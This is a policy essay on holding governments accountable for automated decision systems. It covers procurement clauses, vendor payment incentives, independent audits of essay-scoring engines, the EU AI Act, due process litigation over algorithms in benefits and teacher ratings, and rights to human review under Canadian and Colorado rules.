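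The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, then turned the buying memorandum into a standard clause. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains that the March 2026 draft covered any contract "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities". Its duties began with disclosing every AI system used in the work. A second draft in June applied only to large language models. The final rules took effect on October 19, 2026 and include changes that some industry groups had requested, according to Robles's *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (2026). A clause limited to large language models would miss much of the software that has harmed people in public programmes, including the algorithm that set home care hours in Arkansas.

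OMB also told agencies in a December 2025 memorandum to write two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", into their contracts for language models. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on them the following October (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). These principles show that purchasing terms reflect the buyer's priorities. An administration can add or drop a condition by memorandum, which is a weakness in any safeguard that exists only in purchasing policy.

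Texas set its rules in a statute, Senate Bill 1964, which has been in force since September 2025. It covers state agencies and local governments and requires the state's Department of Information Resources to write an ethics code and minimum standards for AI. The strictest standards apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, decisions that significantly affect a person's access to a government service. A benefits system that refuses claims clearly fits that description. An essay-scoring engine is harder to classify, because it is debatable whether a test score controls access to a service. The statute is still stronger than a contract term in one respect, because an agency cannot bargain it away for a lower price.

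### How the vendor earns its money

Payment terms can undo the other conditions, because they determine which mistakes cost the vendor money. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began a test of this in January 2026. Under its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies review whether Medicare should cover certain treatments in six states, including New Jersey and Texas. These treatments include skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators, which officials regard as prone to waste or fraud. A doctor can request approval in advance or have the company review the claim after treatment, before Medicare pays. Medicare planned to run the model until the end of 2031.

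The companies may use AI to sort and assess requests, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. The companies receive a share of the spending their reviews prevent, and Medicare adjusts that payment based on quality measures. Doctors can resubmit refused requests, and patients keep their usual right to appeal denied claims.

On paper, WISeR has the human review that Rupp's clauses call for. But the reviewing clinician works for a company that earns more when Medicare spends less and earns nothing directly from a correct approval. Defenders can fairly point to the quality adjustment, and to the fact that ordinary Medicare gives doctors a reason to provide too much care because it pays for each service. Medicare can measure whether the adjustment is large enough to offset the reward for refusing. It could have outside clinicians re-examine a sample of refusals and publish how many they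 would have approved.

School testing has a milder version of the problem. If a vendor receives a fixed price per student, each answer it sends to a human scorer reduces its profit, and the vendor usually knows more than the state about where to set the routing thresholds. The state could put a minimum share of human scoring in the contract. It could also pay for each answer scored by a human, but the vendor would then profit from sending human scorers more answers than necessary. A fixed minimum with state approval of the routing rules looks like the better arrangement, and Rupp's clauses already provide for the approval.

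### Whether agencies can use the power they have

The case for contracts depends on vendors accepting tough terms to avoid losing the business, which is doubtful in a market as small as state testing. New Jersey had only two bidders and held firm, which led to a delay of about a year. A state with a federal testing deadline and an expiring contract may not be able to wait that long.

Even the federal government, one of the world's largest customers, met strong resistance from industry when the GSA released its March draft. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the June draft exempts trade secrets from the duty to supply documentation, caps what contractors owe when a system has to be taken out of service, and gives them written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government can terminate for cause. Some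 of these terms are ordinary fairness. The trade secret exemption weakens accountability most, because a vendor can describe much of a scoring model as a trade secret. States could improve their bargaining position by adopting the same core clauses as one another, so that a company refusing them would lose many customers at once.

The next difficulty is buyers' expertise. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells, a scholar of public purchasing, calls the European clauses an "empty regulatory shell". Sanchez-Graells argues that only a few well-staffed buyers could fill in the blank annexes, and that they would have thought of similar terms anyway. The rest will copy a technical standard or ask bidders to propose their own accuracy levels, and so accept the vendor's rules while believing the contract protects them. Sanchez-Graells would give an independent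 authority the power to decide which AI purchases may go ahead.

This criticism is right about the blanks, but some agencies can fill them more easily than others. State testing is probably the easiest case, since departments employ measurement staff, have advisory committees and can borrow published rules for agreement between scorers. A county office buying software to flag benefit fraud has no comparable committee and no agreed measure of whether a flag is correct. Mulligan and Bamberger proposed that agencies share central teams of technologists, modeled on two federal groups, the US Digital Service and 18F. The Trump administration turned the US Digital Service into the Department of Government Efficiency in January 2025 and closed 18F that March, so a state that wants such a team will have to build its own.

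Governments acquire some software without a tender. In the first empirical study of how American cities' purchasing practices shape their use of AI, Johnson, Eslami and colleagues (2024) examined the ordinary routines through which governments acquire most of their AI. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* discusses how local governments can review AI that may bypass the usual call for bids. A purchase can be too small to need one, or a supplier can add an AI feature to a product the city already has. The federal memorandum leaves similar gaps because it exempts common commercial products with AI inside them and AI that a contractor chooses to use on its own initiative.

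State testing contracts are far too large to escape a tender, but the same gap opens when a vendor proposes machine scoring halfway through a contract, because the competition is over and the state has no rival offer. The best protection is to include an inventory clause and a right to approve changes in the original contract. For small purchases, a more promising answer is a law like the Texas statute, whose duties depend on what the software is used to decide rather than what it costs.

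Mulligan and Bamberger object that the people the software will affect have no part in procurement, a problem that better contract clauses cannot fully solve. Federal law exempts contracts from the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge an award. Mulligan and Bamberger therefore want agencies to treat the adoption of such systems as policymaking, with expert reasons on the record, public impact assessments and designs that let staff see and question the values built into the software. Agencies would still buy from vendors, but they would first have to justify the purchase publicly.

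An agency can meet part of this objection by publishing its AI clauses for comment before it calls for bids, which takes little besides time. The GSA did so in 2026. Anyone could respond, but contractors had money at stake and law firms to follow each draft, and the June revisions largely favored the contractors. A state education department that did the same would need to seek out parents, teachers and students, who seldom read procurement notices.

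## The view that someone independent must test the system

A contract can give a state the right to inspect its vendor's system, but the state then decides whether to inspect, what to look for and whether to share the result. People who want an outside test object that both the vendor and the state agency hope to find that the system works. The vendor wants to keep the contract and sell to other states. The agency chose the system, told the public it was reliable and budgeted for the savings. If the scoring engine is wrong, the agency has to reissue scores, answer to legislators and perhaps find hundreds of human scorers at short notice.

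The interest that an agency shares with its vendor matters even when everyone is honest, because it mostly affects what people think to check. Texas checked its engine on a random sample that left out the automatic zeros, and the agency and Cambium had written the rules for those zeros. An examiner who had no part in writing the rules would probably have started with the zeros.

New Jersey's retraining rule has a different weakness, because the human scorers who check the engine work for Cambium's subcontractor. Cambium would pay for a bad result, and it also pays the people whose scores determine whether the result is bad. This isn't evidence that anyone has skewed a score, but the state is relying on good faith when it could have used independent readers.

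### Who examines, and what they can see

Specialists classify audits by the examiner's relation to the product. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer examines it, directly or through a hired adviser, usually to check whether the supplier has kept to the contract. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent of both the supplier and the customer.

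| Examiner | What the examiner can see | What the examiner is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Everything, including code, training answers and old versions of the engine | Faults that would be expensive to admit |
| Agency, or an adviser it hires | Scores, reports and whatever the contract opens up | Faults in the agency's own choices, such as its condition codes |
| Outside body | Only what a law or contract obliges the others to hand over | Anything the others can lawfully withhold |

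The vendor has the most access to the system but is its least independent examiner, while an outsider with no legal right to data may see little more than published averages. Most proposals for independent audits try to give an outsider something close to the vendor's access.

A third-party audit may not be independent, because the company under examination often picks and pays the auditor. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit schemes in fields including organic food, company accounts and nursing homes. They concluded that an outside audit can be little different from a company checking itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences. Their example is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants and commissioned an audit from a consultancy. The auditors reviewed the documentation for one assessment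 but did not independently evaluate HireVue's data or models, and HireVue made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the report. New Jersey's outside check on equating has a mild form of this problem, since the vendor secures the reviewer. Federal peer review avoids it, but the reviewers examine documents and never run the engine.

### What an auditor of a scoring engine would need

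*Artificial Intelligence* (2021) contains much of the answer. It is a framework for examining government AI from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO did not design it for essays, but its procedures apply to them without much trouble.

The auditor should draw a fresh sample of answers without the vendor's help. GAO suggests testing a system on data that is new to it. In Texas, Cambium retrained the engine on part of the random sample that humans had scored, so those answers could not fairly test the final models. The auditor's sample should also include the automatic zeros. New Jersey's vendor must keep each essay for two years, so an auditor could choose essays long after the season, when nobody can prepare for the audit. Preparation can distort an inspection. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients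 found the wards cleaner during inspections.

Human scorers then have to read the sample without seeing the engine's score or each other's. Two scorers should read each answer, because the engine's rate of agreement with them means little unless the auditor knows how often two people agree. The scorers must use the state's own rubric and sample answers, or the audit will measure the difference between two rubrics. They should not work for the vendor or its subcontractors.

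The sample need not be enormous. If the engine matches a human scorer on a share p of the answers, an auditor who reads n randomly chosen answers can estimate that share to within about

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

with 95% confidence. For an engine that agrees with people 70% of the time, 900 answers give a margin of three percentage points. That is enough to tell a clear pass from a clear failure under New Jersey's rule, though not to separate 69% from 71%.

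The auditor needs about that many answers for every group of students whose results it wants to report, since a good overall figure can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Even a competent tester can easily overlook such errors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, regularly tests facial recognition software and had the independence and access to measure differences between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it did not do so until 2019, after an outside study called Gender Shades had drawn attention to them. It then found that some software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

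GAO also tells auditors to look for a record of every change to the system and for limits on drift. Drift happens when new inputs no longer resemble the training data, or when the relationship between inputs and correct outputs changes. For essays, the log would have to show which version of the engine scored which answers, when the vendor retrained it and what threshold it set for sending an answer to a human. Otherwise an auditor in October might test a different version from the one that scored the essays in April.

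It is less clear whether the auditor also needs the engine's code. Participants in GAO's expert forum wanted outside assessors to receive a copy of the model or its code. Raji and colleagues think less access can be enough, and point to NIST's face recognition tests, in which companies run their models through a special interface and keep them confidential. With similar access, an auditor could submit essays, including pairs that differ in a single feature such as length, and record the scores. This would show whether the engine treats students fairly. If it doesn't, finding out why would usually require the training answers and perhaps the code.

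Finally, the auditor must be free to publish. Raji and colleagues propose a public register with a summary of every audit, so that a company cannot suppress a bad report or edit it before publication. They also describe a more lenient practice from financial regulation, in which the regulator keeps a defect private if the firm fixes it within twelve months. That would work badly for school tests, because a wrong score may put a student in a remedial class before the twelve months are over. One risk of publication is that companies can use a favourable audit as advertising. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed 100% accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while it faced lawsuits over how it had collected the faces.

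### Who would carry out the audits

Raji and colleagues want an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public interest body. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The new board would vet auditors, define the scope of an audit, set rules on independence and discipline auditors who broke them. Public interest groups, law firms and journalists could qualify as auditors alongside academics. Academics tend to study what is new to their field and may neglect what worries the people affected.

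They also propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help auditors decide where to look. They concede that complaints are an uneven guide, because residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods report some local problems less often. In state testing, an auditor who waited for complaints might spend most of the year on prosperous districts that have the staff to query scores, so a fixed schedule or a random choice of grades looks safer.

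GAO's framework describes how to audit an AI system but leaves the choice of auditor to others. It covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and for each it lists questions to ask, documents to collect and people to interview. In one procedure, the auditor runs test cases through the models to see whether the results hold up. GAO wrote the framework for state and local governments as well as federal agencies, but it does not require states to use it.

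A state could have its own auditor test the system, without creating a new institution or waiting for Congress. In New Jersey the legislature appoints the state auditor for a five-year term, and in Texas the state auditor works under a committee of legislative leaders, so neither reports to the education department. State auditors generally have a legal right to see an agency's records, and they routinely publish their reports.

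State auditors are a little less independent than they look, since a legislature that welcomed the savings from machine scoring also controls their budget. That flaw seems tolerable, because the auditor did not choose the vendor and does not have to defend the choice. A more practical problem is that the auditor's right to see records may cover the agency but not the vendor. The state would have to write access to the scoring engine, the logs and the stored essays into the vendor's contract before signing it.

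Skilled staff are also scarce. Ariga (2023), then GAO's chief data scientist, told the Senate that federal agencies were each struggling to hire and keep people with digital skills. State audit offices are unlikely to find it easier. They could hire measurement specialists for the sampling and scoring, as long as the specialists answered to the auditor and had no recent work for the vendor or the department. The second condition may be hard to meet because many experts in the field advise states or companies.

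### Exam scoring and benefits in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers systems of this kind, but it relies on outside testing much less than one might expect. Its high-risk list includes exam scoring and, in the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page explains that systems used in education can determine the course of someone's schooling and career, and so their ability to earn a living.

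Before a high-risk system goes into service, a conformity assessment must establish that it meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. For some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, an outside organisation may have to assess the provider's quality management and technical documentation. National authorities approve these organisations, which are called notified bodies.

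For education and benefits, the provider, normally the company that developed the system, makes the assessment itself. The European Commission's *Article 43* states that this procedure "does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". Public authorities that use the system have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. The law therefore does not require anyone besides the provider and the public authority to test an exam-scoring engine before it scores an exam. Even where the Act calls for a notified body, the provider can usually choose which one.

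The Act allows outside scrutiny later. National regulators enforce it, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through those regulators. The Commission may also extend notified-body assessment to education and benefits without a new act of parliament, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether enough notified bodies exist. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the Commission will have little experience of self-assessment to draw on for some time.

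Those rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, which Euronews (2025) reported would cover the evaluation of school exams, among other uses. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the final amendments and moved the date for exam scoring and benefits to 2 December 2027. If a provider puts a system into service before that date and does not significantly change its design, the rules do not apply to it at first, but any system meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An exam board could therefore start using an engine in 2027 and keep it for nearly three years before the provider had to complete even its own assessment.

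EU legislators justified the delay by saying that technical standards were missing and national authorities were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were "more cosmetic than real" and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while supporters of outside audits think it demands too little of exam-scoring systems. The delay satisfies neither side.

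### Objections, and how far the replies go

The missing standards reflect a general lack of agreement about what an audit of AI should contain. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on high-risk systems, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on providers' quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that has since been updated. Without a common standard, honest auditors can reach different verdicts, and a company can shop around for the more lenient one. Raji and colleagues report a study in which food safety inspectors inspecting the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code.

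Essay scoring is easier to test than most uses of AI, because a contract like New Jersey's contains figures that an auditor can check. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to ask narrow questions that they can answer using existing rules, such as, in this case, whether the engine matched human scorers at least 70% of the time. In the food safety case, a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and more consistent. Benefits systems are harder to test. A trained caseworker can redo an eligibility decision from the file, because the law determines the right answer, but nobody can tell whether a fraud alert is correct until somebody investigates.

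The evidence on who pays the auditor is stronger, and it supports the critics. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, in which auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones. Across nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. These findings come from other industries, and Raji and colleagues call their own selection incomplete, but they count against any scheme in which a testing company hires its own examiner. A state can avoid the problem by paying auditors from the state auditor's budget or from a fund that all vendors pay into, and by having someone other than the vendor assign them. Regularly rotating auditors is less clearly useful, because each new auditor has to learn the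 system.

Vendors and agencies also worry about test security, because states reuse questions to keep scores comparable between years and can't reuse one that has leaked. But educator committees and hundreds of temporary scorers already see these questions under confidentiality rules, so a few auditors would add little risk. Auditors can also work inside the vendor's secure platform, or wait to examine a question until the state has retired it.

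Cost is a reasonable concern. Raji and colleagues cite an estimate that American listed companies spend an average of $2.2 million on meeting the financial reporting rules that followed Enron. But an audit of essay scoring could be much cheaper. Texas checks its scoring engine for seven groups of students. Reading 900 answers from each group twice would take at most 12,600 readings per essay question, and fewer in practice because the groups overlap. At $10 a reading, which is well above what the state's own estimates for hand scoring imply, one question would cost about $126,000 and all eight of the state's essays about $1 million. That is roughly a fifteenth to a twentieth of the extra $15 million to $20 million a year that the Texas agency says hand scoring would cost. Analysis and management would add to the total, but auditing only two or three grades a year would cut it sharply.

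Timing is harder to fix, because New Jersey released its spring scores in August and a full audit could easily take until winter, after schools had placed students in courses. An auditor could do part of the work earlier. New Jersey trained its 2026 engine on practice tests from the previous autumn, and an auditor could have held back some of those answers from training and used them to test the engine before any score counted.

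Even a prompt, well-funded audit examines only a sample of essays. It might show that the engine scores students who are learning English too harshly, and force the vendor to correct it for the following year. But it would not show whether the engine had misjudged a particular student's essay, because the auditor probably did not read that essay.

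## The view that people are owed reasons and a human decision

Suppose an audit finds that a scoring engine gives a seriously wrong mark to one essay in a hundred. A testing director would call that a good result, but in a grade of 100,000 students it means 1,000 wrong marks, and the low error rate doesn't help the students who got them. People who argue for individual rights focus on those students. They hold that a government taking something away from a person has to explain why and let the person put their case to a human who can change the outcome.

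The idea is old in American law, but Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that computers had undermined the procedures that put it into practice. Agencies used to make rules in public, after inviting comments, and then apply them to people one at a time, with notice and a hearing. Software merges the two steps. Programmers inevitably alter a rule when they turn it into code, and the altered rule then decides every case even though no one has debated it.

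Citron's best-known example is the benefits system that Colorado introduced in 2004. Within three years, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. Some of these rules denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that were not in the law. Hearings were a poor remedy because, as Citron put it, hearing officers tend to "presume a computer system's infallibility". Citron therefore wanted officials to look for errors themselves instead of relying on claimants to prove them, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they had trusted the computer.

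Most American proposals for regulating AI have concentrated on checking systems before and during use. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) would add an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. The European Union's data protection law already gives people similar rights over fully automated decisions, including a right to have a human intervene. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds a practical argument for such a right, which is that a person who contests one decision can uncover an error that affects many others.

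### Weighing a machine-scored essay

American courts decide how much process a government owes with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability payments and wanted a hearing before they stopped. The Court ruled that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because such decisions rest mainly on medical records. To get there it weighed how much the person stood to lose, how likely the existing procedure was to go wrong and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what the safeguard would cost the government. As a rough formula, the government owes the safeguard if

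(fall in the chance of a wrong decision) × (what the person would lose) > cost of the safeguard

Judges do not do this arithmetic, but it shows what the two sides would argue about. For example, a New Jersey student might score 447 in English, three points below the passing mark, on a test whose essay only the engine read.

The student could lose a diploma, or at least get it late. The state would reply that nobody has lost anything yet, since the student can retake the test or submit a portfolio. That reply is strong in the autumn of the final school year but much weaker by June, when a college or an employer is waiting.

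On the risk of error, the state would point to the engine's overall record, and *Mathews* supports that approach. The Court looked at risk "as applied to the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". But New Jersey's contract allows the engine to differ from the human score by more than a point on up to 10% of answers. Such a miss wouldn't affect whether a student far above the passing mark passes, but it could for a student at 447. The state can identify in advance the students just below the mark whose essays no human has read, so a lawyer could fairly argue that they are not rare exceptions.

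The extra safeguard would be a human reading. About 25,000 of 100,000 students fell short in English in 2026. Reading each of their essays twice, at a high estimate of $10 a reading, would cost about $500,000, or 1.7% of a year's payments under the Cambium contract, which also covers other grades. Reading only the essays of students within a few points of the mark would cost far less. The five months between the test and its results probably left enough time for these readings.

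The value of a second reading is less clear. Two trained scorers in Texas often disagreed about the same essay, so some marks would change without the new one being clearly better. If the state rereads only the essays of students who failed, nearly all the mistakes it corrects will be marks that were too low, and some students who deserved to fail will pass. That seems acceptable, because due process protects people against wrongly losing something, and an undeserved pass takes nothing from anyone else. On balance, these figures support a human reading for students just below the pass mark.

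The balance tips the other way if the student asks the state to find out why the engine went wrong. Citron thought the *Mathews* test handled this badly, because working out a system's logic has a high fixed cost while the benefit builds up across many cases. If the investigation costs $200,000 and a wrong result costs each student $5,000, a judge considering one student's case would refuse to order it. The investigation would be worth the cost if the same fault affected more than 40 students, but the judge may have no way to know that. A class action is one answer, and *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes another, a right for affected groups to contest a system together.

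A state would also cite *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that a medical school did not have to give a hearing to a student it dismissed for poor clinical work. Courts defer to academic judgements because the people making them are experts who know the student's work. It is doubtful that this reasoning covers a mark no teacher gave. The state could answer that educators chose the sample essays and scored the training answers, and a court might accept this.

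### What students won in the graduation test cases

The argument above assumes that a diploma counts as property. A federal appeals court settled that question for its region in *Debra P. v. Turlington* (1981). In 1978, Florida had passed a law requiring students to pass a literacy test to graduate, and gave them about thirteen months' notice. After three rounds of testing, about 20% of Black seniors had failed, compared with 1.9% of white seniors. Many of the Black students had spent their first school years in segregated schools.

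The court held that students who attended school and passed their courses could expect a diploma, and that Florida could not take it away without fair notice. It also held that a test would be fundamentally unfair if it covered material the schools had not taught. Florida had to wait until 1983 to withhold diplomas, and first had to show that its schools taught what the test covered. It did so, mainly with surveys of districts and teachers, and the courts then let it require students to pass the test to graduate.

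Texas defended its own graduation test in *GI Forum v. Texas Education Agency* (2000). Black and Hispanic students failed it much more often than white students, and Judge Edward Prado accepted that the gap was large enough to require a justification. He found that the state had justified the test with evidence that it measured what schools taught and met professional standards. Students also had at least eight chances to pass before their scheduled graduation, and schools had to help those who failed.

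The two rulings suggest that a court reviewing machine scoring would start with the evidence from measurement experts and how many more chances students get, although neither ruling depended on who or what marked the answers. A state like New Jersey is in a fairly good position on both counts. A student would have a better chance challenging something specific, such as a rule that gives an automatic zero with no way to have a person review it. The rulings are also of little help when the consequences are less serious. Courts have seldom treated a place in a particular class as property, so a student placed in remedial English because of a wrong score probably has no constitutional claim.

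### Teachers and home care users who could not check the calculation

Houston's teachers did have a recognised property interest, because their contracts protected their jobs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes how the district rated them. SAS's software compared the growth in the test scores of a teacher's pupils with average growth across the state, and then calculated

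index = growth score ÷ standard error

where the standard error reflects how uncertain the growth score is. An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest of five ratings. As the teachers' expert observed, there is no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but they led to different ratings. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

SAS kept its equations and code secret even from the district, which never checked a score or paid anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert had much more access than a teacher would have, but still could not reproduce the scores. The district told teachers that correcting a mistake in one score would mean paying SAS to run the whole analysis again, and that this could change every other teacher's report.

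The judge, Stephen Smith, relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers fired over drug tests. The appeals court found it unfair that the controllers could not have their samples retested, because the samples no longer existed. Smith thought the teachers' position was in one respect worse, since everyone agrees on what a drug test measures. He wrote that if an agency makes high-stakes decisions with a secret formula that people cannot challenge, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone, and he did not order SAS to reveal anything.

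The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them, and Smith replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". So the teachers had a right to check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly, but no right to scores that measured teaching well. The opinion let the due process claim go to trial, but the parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers, a national union, said that Houston could no longer use the scores to dismiss teachers because it had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

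A court following the Houston opinion would probably ask whether a student could see the essay and get a fresh reading. The opinion does not give students a right to see a scoring engine's code. A Houston teacher's score depended on the results of pupils all over Texas, so nobody could check it from the outside. An essay score depends on the essay, so any trained reader with the rubric can mark it again. A state that refused to show the essay and refused a fresh reading would be in much the same position as Houston.

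A home care case in Idaho shows what can come out when people get to examine the formula behind a decision. The state used a formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and when many budgets fell, it at first called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the budgets violated due process because the formula was unreliable and the notices gave people too little information to challenge their budgets. Richard Eppink, the American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who brought the case, said afterwards that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build the formula. Idaho had made the formula itself, so the secrecy did not come from a vendor.

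Nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to recommend hours of care until 2016, when the state switched to an algorithm. Lecher (2018) reported in The Verge that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. A lawsuit revealed that the vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes, and that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which mostly reduced people's hours. But the Arkansas courts stopped the state from using the algorithm because officials had not told the public about it when they invited comments on the new rules. This is close to Citron's complaint that rules are made in private through code. The ruling's value as a precedent is limited, because a state can fix the problem by properly announcing the same algorithm.

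All these people needed lawyers and waited years for a ruling. They were also suing public bodies. The Constitution binds a school district or a Medicaid agency, but it ordinarily does not bind the company that supplied the software.

### Rights that legislators and ministries have written down

Canada has tried to settle in advance how much human involvement a decision needs. Its Treasury Board, the ministerial committee that oversees federal administration, issued the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in 2019 and has amended it since. Before a department uses a system, it fills in a questionnaire about the decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a score, which determines an impact level from I to IV. The table shows the duties in the original 2019 version.

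| Level | Likely effect of the decision | Who decides | Explanation to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, and brief | The system may decide alone | General information, such as a list of common questions |
| II | Moderate, probably short-lived | The system may decide alone | On request, after a refusal |
| III | High, hard to reverse | A human makes the final decision | With every refusal |
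| IV | Very high, irreversible | A human makes the final decision | With every refusal |

Outside review also becomes stricter as the level rises, and a level IV system needs the Treasury Board's approval. The government must keep the right to inspect and test a vendor's software. Scaling the requirements by level is sensible because it avoids spending the same effort on a parking permit and a refugee claim. The main weakness is that the department answers the questionnaire about its own project, so it has a reason to find the effects moderate. A delayed diploma could plausibly be rated level II, where no human is necessary, or level III. The directive covers only federal bodies, and Canadian provinces run the schools, so nobody has had to decide which level applies.

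Colorado's legislature passed the first broad American law on AI in consequential decisions in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. In August 2025 it postponed the law to June 2026. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026), an analysis of the bill's costs, reports that in April 2026 a federal court ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law, or any amended version, while the office wrote its rules and the AI company xAI pursued a legal challenge. On May 14 the governor signed the replacement, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes as a shift from regulating "high-risk" systems towards transparency and consumer rights.

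From January 1, 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions in fields including education, employment and public benefits. A person who gets a bad result must receive a plain explanation within thirty days, including the software's role. They can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the law defines better than most. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's output.

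The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would not let an organisation explain a decision merely by saying that someone failed to meet its internal standards. If a score was a main reason for the decision, the organisation would have to show the person the score and tell them what data went into it. Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that the reviewer should be independent of the first decision-maker where feasible and could not use an automated decision tool for the review. Seyfarth, another law firm, adds that the organisation would have 45 days to finish the review and would have to suspend the unfavourable decision in the meantime where possible.

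Very little of this would help a student with a wrong essay score. The statute does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A school can meet its duties through its existing FERPA procedures, as long as families have a reasonable way to request corrections and, where it applies, reconsideration. FERPA lets a family get a wrongly recorded mark corrected, but not dispute whether the work deserved the mark. The law also binds "a person doing business in Colorado", which does not clearly describe a state education department, although the legislature's analysts expected the law to create some work for state agencies.

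People accused of benefit fraud could fare no better, because the definition of a consequential decision leaves out certain technologies used for fraud prevention. That exclusion might cover a system like Michigan's.

The act also guarantees human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Enforcement is weak because people cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it, usually after giving the offender sixty days to fix the violation. Business groups still find the act burdensome. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for a year's delay and objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" would not be binding. That promise is discouraging for people who receive wrong scores, because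 most such errors are unintentional.

California's rules, which start on the same day, do not cover government decisions because they apply to businesses above a certain size (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### Decisions that software should not make at all

Some critics think a right of appeal concedes too much, because a machine still makes the decision and a person has to undo it. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues against letting automated adjudication spread through contracts. It holds that vulnerable people should not give up basic rights even if someone calculates that they would be "better off" on average, just as people do not give up jury trials because a statistical model convicts fewer innocent people.

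Ofqual, the English exam regulator, applies a version of this view. Its 2024 policy on AI bars exam boards from using AI as the sole marker of students' work, and lists bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency among its reasons. Boards may still use AI to check the quality of human marking. Four years earlier, when the pandemic cancelled exams, Ofqual had used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted. The model kept national results in line with earlier years, as intended, but lowered almost 40% of A-level grades. Students protested against being judged by their schools' past results, and the government dropped the model within days.

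Ofqual's rule would require New Jersey and Texas to reverse their present arrangement and use their scoring engines only to check human scorers. The New Jersey Education Association, the state's largest teachers' union, has supported bills to abolish the graduation test, so even that change would leave its main concern unresolved. If no single test could keep a student from graduating, a wrong mark from any scorer would matter less. The union's position on graduation is reasonable, but it goes well beyond machine scoring, and adopting it would not affect the accountability ratings that depend on the same essays.

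In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a case against a whole class of software that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about them on the prediction, such as holding a defendant in jail or refusing a loan. They examine eight applications and find the same faults in each. Social outcomes are hard to predict. The thing a model predicts, such as a new arrest, is often a poor substitute for what the agency cares about, such as crime. Even a correct prediction doesn't show which decision would help, and the people affected have little means of contesting it. They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it, and that better accuracy alone is not enough.

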